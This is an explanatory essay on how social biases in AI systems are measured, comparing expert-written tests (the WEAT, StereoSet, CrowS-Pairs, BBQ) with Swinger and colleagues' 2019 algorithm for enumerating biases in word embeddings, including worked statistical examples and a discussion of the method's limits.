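# Automated enumeration of social biases in AI systems as an alternative to expert-written lists

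## Why bias tests have relied on lists written by experts

A social bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic difference in how the system represents or treats social groups. A language model may complete sentences about nurses with "she" and sentences about engineers with "he". A program that ranks job applicants may score one group's applications lower than another's. People have to judge whether such a difference is wrong by asking what it does and to whom. Most AI systems learn from text, images or records that people produced, so they pick up the patterns in that material, including the ugly ones.

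An audit for social bias usually starts with someone listing which groups to compare, such as women and men, and what to compare them on, such as words about careers and words about family. The audit then measures associations, which are links between a group and a word, trait or outcome that nobody has yet judged harmful or harmless. Its weakness is that it cannot find a bias that nobody put on the list. Automated enumeration is the proposed alternative, in which an algorithm produces the list of candidate biases and people or further tests check it. But there are some good arguments for expert-written lists, whose history starts in a psychology laboratory.

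### From reaction times to word vectors

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which a participant sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, flower names and pleasant words share a key, and insect names and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the experimenter swaps the pairing. People sort faster when they already associate the concepts that share a key, so the difference in speed serves as a measure of the association. The experimenters then used the same procedure with European American and African American first names, and participants were faster when the European American names shared a key with the pleasant words. The experimenters chose the two target concepts, the attribute and the individual words in advance.

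Nearly two decades later, computer scientists carried the design over to word embeddings. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A program computes the numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs across a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure of "similar direction" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

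$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_n v_n}{\text{length of } u \times \text{length of } v}$$

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction, known as the dot product, is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25. The score is 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. Vectors at right angles score 0.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, let cosine similarity stand in for reaction time. (The journal *Science* published a revised version in 2017, and later papers usually cite that one.) Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four sets of words: two target sets X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two attribute sets A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

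$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

A positive score means that w lies closer to the A words than to the B words. The test statistic sums the scores in X and subtracts the scores in Y:

$$\text{test statistic} = \sum_{i} s(x_i) - \sum_{j} s(y_j)$$

The effect size is the gap between the two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Its maximum is 2.

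Here is the whole calculation with two names on each side and invented cosines.

| Name | salary | office | home | wedding | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Mike | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10 |

The statistic is (0.30 + 0.20) − (−0.20 − 0.10) = 0.80. The men's mean score is 0.25 and the women's is −0.15, a gap of 0.40. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.206, so the effect size is 0.40 / 0.206, or about 1.94. Dividing every cosine in the table by ten would not change the effect size, because it measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how large the similarities are.

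To test whether chance could explain the result, the researcher pools the names, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the original division. Four names allow only six divisions, far too few to support a conclusion. The actual career and family test used eight men's names and eight women's names, which allow 12,870 divisions.

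On a standard embedding trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, that test gave an effect size of 1.81. Comparing flowers with insects gave 1.50, and comparing European American with African American names, using pleasant and unpleasant words, gave 1.41. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment in which economists sent out nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the name, and found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, those European American names were more closely associated with pleasant words than the African American names were.

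The researchers who developed the WEAT reported finding every linguistic bias documented in psychology that they had looked for. That record is impressive, but it is limited to biases psychologists had already documented. The researchers also took all their word lists from the psychologists' studies, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing words to suit the result. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) lists ten tests in the published WEAT. The ones about people cover ethnicity, gender, health and age, according to the inventory in *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024). None covers religion or disability, among much else.

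### Benchmarks written by hand

As language models replaced plain embeddings, the typical bias test became a benchmark, a fixed set of sentences or questions that anyone can use to score any model. Three of these benchmarks became templates for later ones.

In *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) chose four domains: gender, profession, race and religion. They took most of their 321 target terms from the public database Wikidata, filtering the entries by hand, and took the gender terms from a 2002 psychology study. For each term, paid crowd workers in the United States wrote triplets made up of a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. Five more workers classified each triplet, and 83% passed this check, leaving 16,995. The bias score is the percentage of cases in which a model assigns the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, so the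 ideal score is 50.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) covers nine categories of bias, narrowed from the list of protected categories kept by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Crowd workers in the United States wrote sentences that state or violate a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied each one with an advantaged group substituted. Workers tended to stick to a few kinds of bias, so the team had to offer a one-dollar bonus for every four examples on four different kinds to fill all nine categories. The final dataset kept 1,508 of the 2,000 pairs. The language model BERT assigned a higher likelihood to the more stereotyping sentence in 60.5% of them, and the larger ALBERT did so in 67.0%.

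The third benchmark, *BBQ*, tests answers to questions. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) again used nine categories, mostly the Commission's, and added two combinations, gender with race and socio-economic status with race. They wrote the 325 templates themselves, and these expand into 58,492 examples. A typical example introduces a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. One version gives no further information, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. A second version supplies the information, to test whether the model still gives the stereotypical answer when it is wrong. When UnifiedQA, the most accurate model in the study, got the uninformative version wrong, it gave the stereotypical answer about 77% of the time.

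The term "expert-written" is therefore slightly imprecise. Researchers set the categories in all three cases, but online workers paid by the piece supplied the stereotypes in two of them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on these lists. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) took its test material from BBQ and StereoSet, *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) treats StereoSet as foundational. Old lists also influence which biases new research tests. The BBQ evaluation in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) covers gender, nationality and religion but not profession, because BBQ has no such category. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four language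 models on twelve "Western societal bias categories" fixed in advance. They used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the WEAT, whose creators had borrowed their words from psychologists. The bias evaluation methods that Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* included the WEAT, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and comparison with predefined lists of harmful words.

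### What experts contribute

Bias tests have relied on expert-written lists partly out of habit, but the WEAT results also provide a serious argument for them. The test comparing flowers and insects had a larger effect size than the test comparing European American and African American names. A program that ranked associations by strength would put the insects first, even though the racial association matters more, and it could not detect the mistake from the effect sizes.

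Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how close each of 50 occupation words was to female words in the embedding, and compared this with the percentage of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. The embedding's link between "nurse" and women therefore accurately reflects, among other things, who works as a nurse, but it could still do harm in a program that screens applicants for nursing jobs. On their account, prejudice is a kind of bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences", so no algorithm can detect it from the associations alone, and somebody has to know the society and its history.

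That knowledge includes the law. An American employer can lose a lawsuit for discriminating on the basis of a category on the Commission's list, which is a decent reason to test models for bias in those categories before testing others, such as handedness.

Experts also make tests whose results have a definite meaning. Each BBQ template cites a source showing that the stereotype exists and does harm, though Parrish and colleagues accepted Wikipedia pages and personal blogs as well as research and news articles. They paired each question, such as "Who is bad at math?", with its opposite, "Who is good at math?" It takes someone who has thought about how a test can mislead to add the second question, which distinguishes a model that reproduces the stereotype, answering "the girl" to the first and "the boy" to the second, from one that merely favours a label and answers "the girl" to both.

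The objections to expert lists concern how much a list can cover and how well people make the lists, so they mostly don't refute this argument.

### What the lists leave out

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues built an early algorithm for enumerating biases in word embeddings. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2019), they argued that no expert can be expected to cover every group, especially without knowing which groups are in the data. They gave the example of an American expert who does not think to test for caste. An embedding trained on web text does not come with a list of the groups it mentions, so an auditor who can list the groups that matter in general may still not know whether the embedding has learned something about, say, a religious minority with distinctive surnames.

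StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs recruited their writers in the United States, and BBQ covers stereotypes current among American English speakers. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits CrowS-Pairs with a broader range of attributes than StereoSet but describes it as focused on US-centric biases. Nangia and colleagues also acknowledge that CrowS-Pairs covers only what is "widely acknowledged to be bias in the United States". Crowd workers asked for stereotypes supply well-known ones, so a benchmark built this way is unlikely to include a prejudice that is common but seldom discussed, or one that no human holds but a model has learned from an obscure part of its training text.

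This matters most when a model scores well. Parrish and colleagues warned that users might take a bias score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased, when the score reflects its behaviour on only 25 templates per category.

The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of groups. With n groups there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so 12 groups make 66 pairs. Swinger and colleagues sorted words into 64 categories by default, such as food and occupations, and testing 66 pairs on every category would take 4,224 separate tests. Intersectional groups, such as Black women, are defined by several attributes at once, and there are many more of them. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 groups when all five are specified, and those groups make 523,776 pairs. If groups can leave some attributes open, as "Black women" leaves age and religion open, there are 3,124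 groups.

At BBQ's rate of 25 templates per category, covering the 1,024 full intersections would take 25,600 templates, more than anyone writes by hand. BBQ has 325. It includes two intersectional categories, but the results there were too inconsistent to show whether the models respond to combinations of attributes at all. CrowS-Pairs allowed only one category tag per example, because allowing several made the tags much less reliable. A worker who wrote about the "angry Black woman" stereotype therefore had to file it under a single category. The example stays in the data, but a score broken down by category cannot show that the stereotype belongs to the combination.

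Most of the 1,024 groups are of no interest, and an expert's job is to know which ones matter. But relying on experts to choose the groups means assuming that the harmful combinations are the ones they already suspect, and an audit is supposed to check that assumption.

### Fragile words and faulty items

Even when a list includes the right groups, the test depends on the words chosen to represent them, which researchers call seed words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers and examined where they came from. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from the social sciences. Some of the sets contained the stereotypes they were supposed to detect. One list for "ugliness" included "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work included "mom". The WEAT's unpleasant words include "cancer", "poverty"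 and "jail", which in some bodies of text will appear more often near words for one group than another for reasons other than dislike.

Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on reviews of romances and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close several published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance but widely different ones for history and biography. A scholar studying whether reviewers write about women more negatively in one genre than in another would therefore reach a conclusion that depended on which list she used. In another case, the lists of "Black" and "white" surnames both contained Harris and Robinson, and the method could hardly distinguish the two sets.

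Even the order of the words can matter. One popular technique finds a "gender direction" from matched pairs such as man and woman, or he and she. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairing, the single dominant direction disappeared. With pairs of words for rich and poor, shuffling produced a direction that fitted the data better than the matched pairs had, which is a bad sign for the technique. They conclude that seeds are "brittle but unavoidable".

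Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found a problem with the WEAT formula itself. The formula uses cosine similarity, which divides by the length of each word's vector, and in common kinds of embedding that length depends on how frequent the word is. A word equally associated with "male" and "female" therefore scores zero only if those two words are equally frequent in the training text. This is often roughly true of gendered pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl", but there is no reason to expect it of pleasant and unpleasant words.

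They also show that if each of the four sets contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, the maximum in either direction, whatever the words are. For example, "door" comes out as significantly more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they are "woman" and "man". The significance is also an artefact, because two target words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5.

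The door and curtain examples overstate the damage to the original findings. The WEAT uses sets of words because single words are noisy, and with eight or more words on each side, the effect size is no longer forced to its maximum. The original tests also gave similar results on a second embedding. However, larger sets don't remove the frequency problem, and the published tests of racial bias rely on pleasant and unpleasant words.

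Benchmarks have comparable defects. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two benchmarks on gender and occupation, WinoBias and Winogender. They asked what each item was supposed to measure and whether it did, as a social scientist would with a questionnaire. They concluded that the benchmarks "frequently lack clear articulations of what is being measured" and rest on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is.

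Some of the sample items that Nangia and colleagues printed to introduce CrowS-Pairs are flawed. One pair replaces "the Middle East" with "the Canada", so a model may prefer the first sentence because the second is bad English. Another contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people". A model's preference between those two could reflect disability, race, or both, but the benchmark records it under disability. Both pairs had passed a check by five annotators. When the same team had new workers re-examine samples from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the workers judged 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items valid. The team had an obvious interest in its own dataset doing better, but even this result leaves a fifth of the sampled CrowS-Pairs items in doubt.

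This evidence undermines the idea that a list is a reliable standard for judging anything else just because a person made it. It is not an argument for automation as such, because an algorithm that builds its tests from words will run into the same frequency effects and confounded words unless its designers deal with them.

### The price of many tests

A short expert list produces fewer false positives on average than a long automatic one because it involves fewer tests. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. At that threshold, ten tests of an unbiased system would produce an average of 0.5 false positives. Testing each of 12 groups on each of 64 word categories takes 768 tests, which would produce about 38. Those 38 would look convincing in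 a table of discovered biases, particularly since readers can usually think of an explanation for each.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 768 tests, it becomes 0.05 / 768, or about 0.000065. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests at or below 5%. However, real but moderate biases will often miss so strict a threshold, and each added test makes it stricter.

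The alternative is to tolerate some false alarms and control their proportion. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. At a rate of 5%, a list of 100 flagged associations should contain, on average, at most about five false ones. Benjamini and Hochberg published the usual procedure in 1995. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k / m, and flags the first k results. With 768 tests, the threshold for the hundredth smallest p-value is about 0.0065, a hundred times the Bonferroni threshold. Swinger and colleagues chose this procedure, at 5%, for their algorithm.

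The choice of correction depends on how the flagged associations will be used. If a person will review each one, a few false ones take only a little extra time to check, and the more lenient rule is sensible. If each flag leads directly to a public accusation or a change in the system, Bonferroni is more suitable. Both corrections protect only against chance. An association caused by unequal word frequencies, or by including "cancer" among the unpleasant words, can have a tiny p-value and pass both.

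## How an algorithm enumerates biases in word embeddings

Swinger and colleagues introduced the idea of letting an algorithm draw up the list in 2019, calling the problem "unsupervised bias enumeration". Their method is unsupervised in the sense that it works without labelled examples. It takes a word embedding and a list of names, with no information about anyone's gender, race or religion, and returns a table of candidate biases. Each column is a group of names and each row is a category of words, such as food or occupations. Each cell holds three words from that category that lie closer to that group than to the others, or is empty if chance could easily explain the link.

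Large language models have since replaced word embeddings in most practical uses, so the algorithm now matters mainly as the origin of the approach. Adam Kalai, who helped create it while at Microsoft Research, later worked on a "Bias Enumeration Algorithm" for ChatGPT, which Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues describe in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024).

Kalai described the origins of the 2019 work in a Microsoft blog post, *What are the biases in my data?* In early 2016, he and some colleagues asked an embedding to complete the analogy "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" and got "nurse". They wrote a short program to generate more such analogies, and one paired "computer programmer" with "homemaker". The program could find only gender bias, because they had typed in "man" and "woman".

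### Parallel differences and clusters

The algorithm relies on two geometric properties of word embeddings. The first, which researchers already knew, is what Swinger and colleagues call the parallel property. Subtracting the vector for "John" from the vector for "Mary" gives an arrow from "John" to "Mary" that is nearly parallel to the arrow from "King" to "Queen". This property is why the analogies work, and it also gives a way to look for bias. If the arrow between two groups of names is parallel to the arrow between two occupations, the embedding links each group to one of the occupations.

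The second property, the cluster property, was new to them. When they scaled all vectors to length 1, names clustered by social group and ordinary words clustered by topic, such as food, education or sports. So an algorithm can get the groups and topics from the embedding itself, then use the parallel property to find the links between them.

### From a list of names to a table of words

Swinger and colleagues took their list of names from the US Social Security Administration's published data on American babies' first names from 1938 to 2017, keeping names given to at least 1,000 children. They ran the algorithm on three public embeddings, word2vec, fastText and GloVe, each of which represents a word with 300 numbers. Word2vec was trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, and the other two were trained on text from the web.

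An embedding has one vector per spelling, so the vector for "May" mostly reflects the month and the verb, and the one for "Virginia" mostly reflects the state. To remove such names, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the names from an equal number of other common words, then dropped the 20% of names that it separated least clearly. This left 6,340 names for the Google News embedding.

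Next, the algorithm sorts the names into n = 12 groups using k-means clustering. K-means starts with 12 provisional centres, assigns each name to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its names, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm also uses k-means to sort the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words and phrases into m = 64 categories. Before that step, the researchers removed any lower-case word whose capitalised form was more common, so that "john" would not count as an ordinary word.

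A category contains 469 words on average. The algorithm assigns each of them to the name group with which it has the highest average cosine similarity, which gives each group about 39 words per category if they divide evenly. It then scores every word w in category j that it has assigned to group i:

$$\text{score} = (\bar{X}_i - \mu)\cdot(\bar{w} - \bar{\mathcal{A}}_j)$$

Here, X̄ᵢ is the average vector of the names in group i, μ is the average of the 12 group averages, w̄ is the word's vector scaled to length 1, and 𝒜̄ⱼ is the average vector of the category. The first bracket is the direction in which the group differs from the other groups, and the second is the direction in which the word differs from other words on the same topic. The dot product is large when the two directions are similar. The algorithm keeps the three words with the highest scores.

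The step is easier to follow in two dimensions. Suppose an embedding contains four names: Giulia at (0.96, 0.28), Marco at (0.80, 0.60), Lars at (0.60, 0.80) and Ingrid at (0.28, 0.96). K-means with two clusters groups Giulia with Marco and Lars with Ingrid. The cluster averages are (0.88, 0.44) and (0.44, 0.88), and the centre μ is (0.66, 0.66), so the first bracket is (0.22, −0.22) for the Italian names and (−0.22, 0.22) for the Nordic ones. The six words in the food category average about (0.61, 0.61).

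| Word | Vector | Average cosine, Italian names | Average cosine, Nordic names | Assigned to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.44 | Italian | 0.220 |
| pesto | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.97 | 0.67 | Italian | 0.150 |
| soup | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.97 | 0.88 | Italian | 0.044 |
| bread | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.88 | 0.97 | Nordic | 0.044 |
| rye | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.67 | 0.97 | Nordic | 0.150 |
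| herring | (0, 1) | 0.44 | 0.88 | Nordic | 0.220 |

"Soup" is closer to the Italian names than "pasta" is, but it gets a much lower score because it is almost as close to the Nordic names. A word scores high when it sets a group apart, even if other words occur with that group more often. If the algorithm keeps two words per group in this small example, it links the Italian names to pasta and pesto and the Nordic names to herring and rye.

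### One score for any number of groups

The original WEAT compares exactly two groups. To avoid testing every pair separately, Swinger and colleagues generalised it to n groups:

$$g(X_1,A_1,\dots,X_n,A_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar{X}_i-\mu)\cdot(\bar{A}_i-\bar{\mathcal{A}})$$

Āᵢ is the average vector of the words chosen for group i, and 𝒜̄ is the average of all the words under consideration. In the toy example, each group's two words contribute about 0.185, which makes g = 0.3696 before rounding. If there is only one group, μ is the average of all the names, because using the group's own average would make the score zero.

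The paper proves three lemmas about this formula. Lemma 1 states that for two groups of equal size, the WEAT statistic is g multiplied by twice the number of names in a group. The toy groups have two names each, so the WEAT statistic should be 4 × 0.3696 = 1.4784, and the original formula gives the same number. The new score therefore extends the WEAT statistic to groups of unequal size.

According to Lemma 2, comparing a single group with all names gives the same score as comparing it with only the names outside the group, up to a factor that depends only on the sizes of the sets. An auditor can therefore ask how an embedding represents one group without having to pick a comparison group.

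Lemma 3 breaks the n-group score down into single-group scores:

$$g(X_1,A_1,\dots,X_n,A_n)=\sum_{i} g(X_i,A_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} g(X_i,A_j)$$

The first sum covers each group with its own words, and the second covers every group with every set of words. The total can be high because one group lies very close to its own words, because groups lie unusually far from each other's words, or both. Since the total doesn't identify which group is responsible, the algorithm calculates a separate p-value for each group in each category. This takes 768 tests, far fewer than comparing every pair of groups would.

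The drawback is that each group's score depends on μ, and therefore on which other groups are in the analysis. If the toy embedding also contained a cluster of French names, μ would move, and a different food might become the most distinctively Italian one. Every group also counts equally towards μ, whether it contains 100 names or 900.

### Testing against random rotations

An algorithm that picks the best three of about 39 words will always find three, even in an embedding where names and words are unrelated. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls it circular analysis, or "double dipping", when researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. The permutation test in the original WEAT avoids this error only because psychologists had fixed the word lists beforehand.

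Swinger and colleagues addressed this with what they call a rotational null hypothesis. A null hypothesis is the default explanation that a significance test tries to rule out, in this case that the alignment between names and words is random. To simulate random alignment, the algorithm applies the same random rotation to all the word vectors and leaves the names where they are. (Strictly, it multiplies the word vectors by a random orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect them.) A rotation preserves every length and angle among the words, so "bread" stays as close to "soup" as before and the food words remain a cluster. The names keep their groups too, so the rotation destroys only the relationship between the two sets. *Moment based gene set tests* (2014) describes similar rotation tests for data on genes, which also multiply the data by random orthogonal matrices and recompute the result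 each time.

After each rotation, the algorithm reassigns the words to their nearest name groups, picks the new top three and records their score. Selecting the words again gives the rotated data the same chance of a high score as the real data had. In the toy example, rotating the six food words by 180 degrees moves "pasta" from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). If the algorithm kept "pasta" and "pesto" for the Italian names, they would score −0.185, and the original score of 0.185 would look impressive by comparison. When it selects again, it picks "herring" and "rye" for the Italian names and gets the original score of 0.185.

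Strong accidental alignments like this are common in two dimensions but much rarer in 300, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.06.

The algorithm repeats the procedure for 10,000 rotations. The p-value is the share of rotations that score at least as high as the real embedding, after adding one to both the count and the total. If 49 rotations score at least that high, the p-value is 50 / 10,001, or about 0.005. Adding one prevents a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that many software packages omit this step and so report impossible zeros, which are particularly harmful when the p-values are then corrected for multiple tests.

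With 10,000 rotations, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so no association, however strong, could have passed the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.000065 for 768 tests. The researchers instead limited the false discovery rate to 5%, which avoids this problem if enough p-values are small. The algorithm flagged 235 associations in the Google News embedding, 160 in fastText and 442 in GloVe. Of the 235, no more than about 12 should be false alarms on average. This figure is approximate because Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, and here the 12 groups compete for the same words.

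### The groups that emerged

The researchers did not know whether clustering names would produce recognisable groups. To find out, they calculated demographic statistics for each group afterwards from US government data, which the algorithm had not used. These are eight of the 12 groups from the Google News embedding, with the food words the algorithm linked to each.

| Sample names | Names in group | Female | Mean birth year | Largest racial or ethnic shares | Linked food words |
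|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna | 845 | 98% | 1968 | 84% white | cookbook, baking, baked goods |
| Marquisha, Latisha, Tyrique | 697 | 89% | 1978 | 48% Black, 47% white | sweet potatoes, macaroni, green beans |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 895 | 78% | 1993 | 95% white | none |
| Kamal, Maryam, Rohan | 317 | 65% | 1991 | 56% white, 32% Asian | saffron, halal, sweets |
| Miguel, Deisy, Violeta | 582 | 56% | 1986 | 70% Hispanic, 21% white | tortillas, salsa, tequila |
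| Yael, Moses, Michal | 125 | 40% | 1989 | 79% white | kosher, hummus, bagel |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon | 398 | 5% | 1984 | 59% white, 32% Black | fried chicken, crawfish, grams |
| Keith, Gabe, Alfred | 499 | 4% | 1976 | 86% white | beef, beer, hams |

The algorithm was not set up to divide names by age, but the group with Janice and the group with Kayla, both mostly female and white, have mean birth years 25 years apart. Two groups are disproportionately Black, one mostly female and the other mostly male, so the algorithm finds intersectional groups without enumerating combinations of attributes. The groups are far from homogeneous, though. The one with Marquisha and Latisha is almost evenly split between Black and white, so the label "Black women" would be inaccurate.

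*Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) takes the more conventional approach of examining combinations of gender, race and class. These groups are more clearly defined, but a procedure based on those three attributes would not have found the cluster of names that includes Yael and Moses.

That cluster is the best evidence for the approach. Swinger and colleagues describe the names as evidently Israeli and note that people might not think to define such a group in advance, since it is a small minority in the United States. Kalai was surprised to find the cluster, which included the names of several of his relatives. The demographic statistics would not have revealed it either, because they have no category for Israelis or Jews, and a group that is 79% white does not stand out in them.

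Judging by the sample names, only the Google News embedding, of the three, produced a distinctly Israeli cluster, which makes the discovery less secure. In GloVe, the Hebrew name Yair appears in a group with Amina, Rani and Safa, so an auditor who used only GloVe might never have seen the Israeli group. The Google News embedding linked its Israeli cluster to "intifada", "settlers" and "disengagement", so years of reporting on Israeli politics may have pulled those names together.

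Some clusters also combine names that an expert would separate. The cluster with Kamal, Maryam and Rohan mixes names common among Muslims with names common among Hindus, and its linked clothing words are "sari", "turban" and "hijab". When a cluster mixes communities like this, the algorithm reports a stereotype about one of them as an association with all of them.

### What a significant association establishes

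Rejecting the rotational null hypothesis shows that a group of names and a set of words are more closely aligned than they would be in a random arrangement. This is a modest conclusion, since few people would expect a system trained on billions of words of news to place the word "synagogue" independently of the name "Yael".

The test cannot establish that a link is harmful, and all of the following associations passed it. In the Google News embedding, a group of women's names is significantly linked to "herself", "hers" and "moms", which mostly reflects English grammar. "Kosher", "hummus" and "bagel" describe foods that many Israelis and Jews do eat. The same row of the table includes "fried chicken", an old racist stereotype about Black Americans. The mostly Hispanic group is linked to "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported".

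The algorithm sorts categories by the total strength of their significant associations, but this order doesn't help much in finding the most serious biases either. In the published table of the top 12 categories, food comes first and crime eleventh.

The researchers cleaned the names but could not do the same for words with several meanings. Among sports words, the algorithm linked "hooker" to a mostly female group of names. A hooker is a player in a rugby scrum, and the neighbouring word "footy" suggests that meaning, but the link to women may come from the word's other meaning, "prostitute". Both meanings share a single vector, so the vector cannot show which one produced the link.

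The rotation test also treats the embedding as fixed, although retraining would give a slightly different one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained word2vec several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. The embeddings all scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on analogies and showed strong gender associations. But on three tests of associations with race, the result was often significant with one seed and not with another. An association can therefore pass all 10,000 rotations and still depend on the random seed. Running the algorithm on several retrained embeddings would be a better check than adding more rotations.

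Ethayarajh and colleagues have a more basic objection. They argue that nobody can tell from the embedding alone whether an association is spurious, because the more often the words occurred together in the training text, the less likely the association is to be a fluke. They were criticizing the WEAT, but the rotation test doesn't use co-occurrence counts either.

Word frequency can also distort the results. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) covers the same three families of embedding and reports a controlled experiment in which changing word frequencies could reverse the sign of a measured bias or reorder the most biased terms. This is a particular problem for an algorithm that outputs only the top three words.

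The null hypothesis itself may also be flawed. Vectors in real embeddings are unevenly spread, so a few directions can dominate cosine similarity. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, evened out the spread in seven models and ran the ten standard WEATs on each. Over 30% of the results changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse. They did not examine the 2019 algorithm, but their finding is probably relevant to it. Names and words from one embedding share its dominant directions, and a random rotation turns the words away from those directions. The real embedding could therefore score higher than its rotated copies partly because its names and words share these directions, regardless of what the words mean.

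The output can still be useful despite these limitations, since a list of candidates is supposed to contain some that fail later checks. But "significant" in this setting means little more than that an association is worth examining.

### What people still supplied

Swinger and colleagues call the algorithm "highly unsupervised", which is accurate for social categories because nobody specified religion or age in advance. But people made several choices that determined which groups could appear.

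The name list matters most. According to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*, the data cover births in the United States and are unedited, so entries such as "Unknown" and "Baby" remain. Names that are common among immigrants appear only if enough American-born children also received them. The researchers' threshold of 1,000 births, which they set partly so that no name would identify a particular person, excludes rarer names. The researchers also chose to count each name once, however many people had it, which gave small communities with distinctive names a better chance of forming a cluster. When they instead sampled names in proportion to the population, the clusters mostly split by gender and age, and an entire cluster could consist of people named Michael.

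People also chose the number of clusters. K-means requires the user to set it, according to scikit-learn's *KMeans* documentation. Swinger and colleagues observe that a few clusters capture some demographic differences and that more clusters give finer distinctions, but they offer no rule for choosing 12. With fewer clusters, the 125 Israeli names might have been merged into a larger group. People also chose the 64 word categories, the vocabulary of 30,000 and the limit of three words per cell. Another choice was to include only lower-case words made of the 26 English letters, a rule that would need replacing for a language such as Hindi, whose script has no capitals.

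The method's main limitation is that it uses names to mark social groups, so a group that shares no distinctive names, such as wheelchair users, cannot form a cluster. Names were a sensible choice because they are plentiful in text and carry a lot of social information. *What is in a name?* (2025) shows that they still affect newer systems that turn whole passages into vectors.

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, criticise the use of names as evidence of gender or race. Black and white parents in the United States choose many of the same names, and Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Many of their objections concern programs that guess a person's identity from a name. Those objections apply less to the 2019 algorithm, which makes no such guess and examines how an embedding represents the name itself. They apply fully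 when a person then looks at five sample names and decides which community the cluster stands for.

These choices also affect Swinger and colleagues' motivating example, an American expert who does not think to test for caste. Names could in principle reveal caste, because South Indian naming conventions often indicate it, as Gautam and colleagues note. But Swinger and colleagues ran the algorithm only on American lists. When they used US census surnames instead of first names, one of the 12 clusters contained Lal, Haddad, Mensah, Vora and Omer, which are South Asian, Arab and West African surnames. A cluster that broad cannot separate one caste from another. Finding caste bias would probably require a list of Indian surnames and many more clusters, and someone would have to think to supply them.

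## Checking the enumerated associations against human stereotypes

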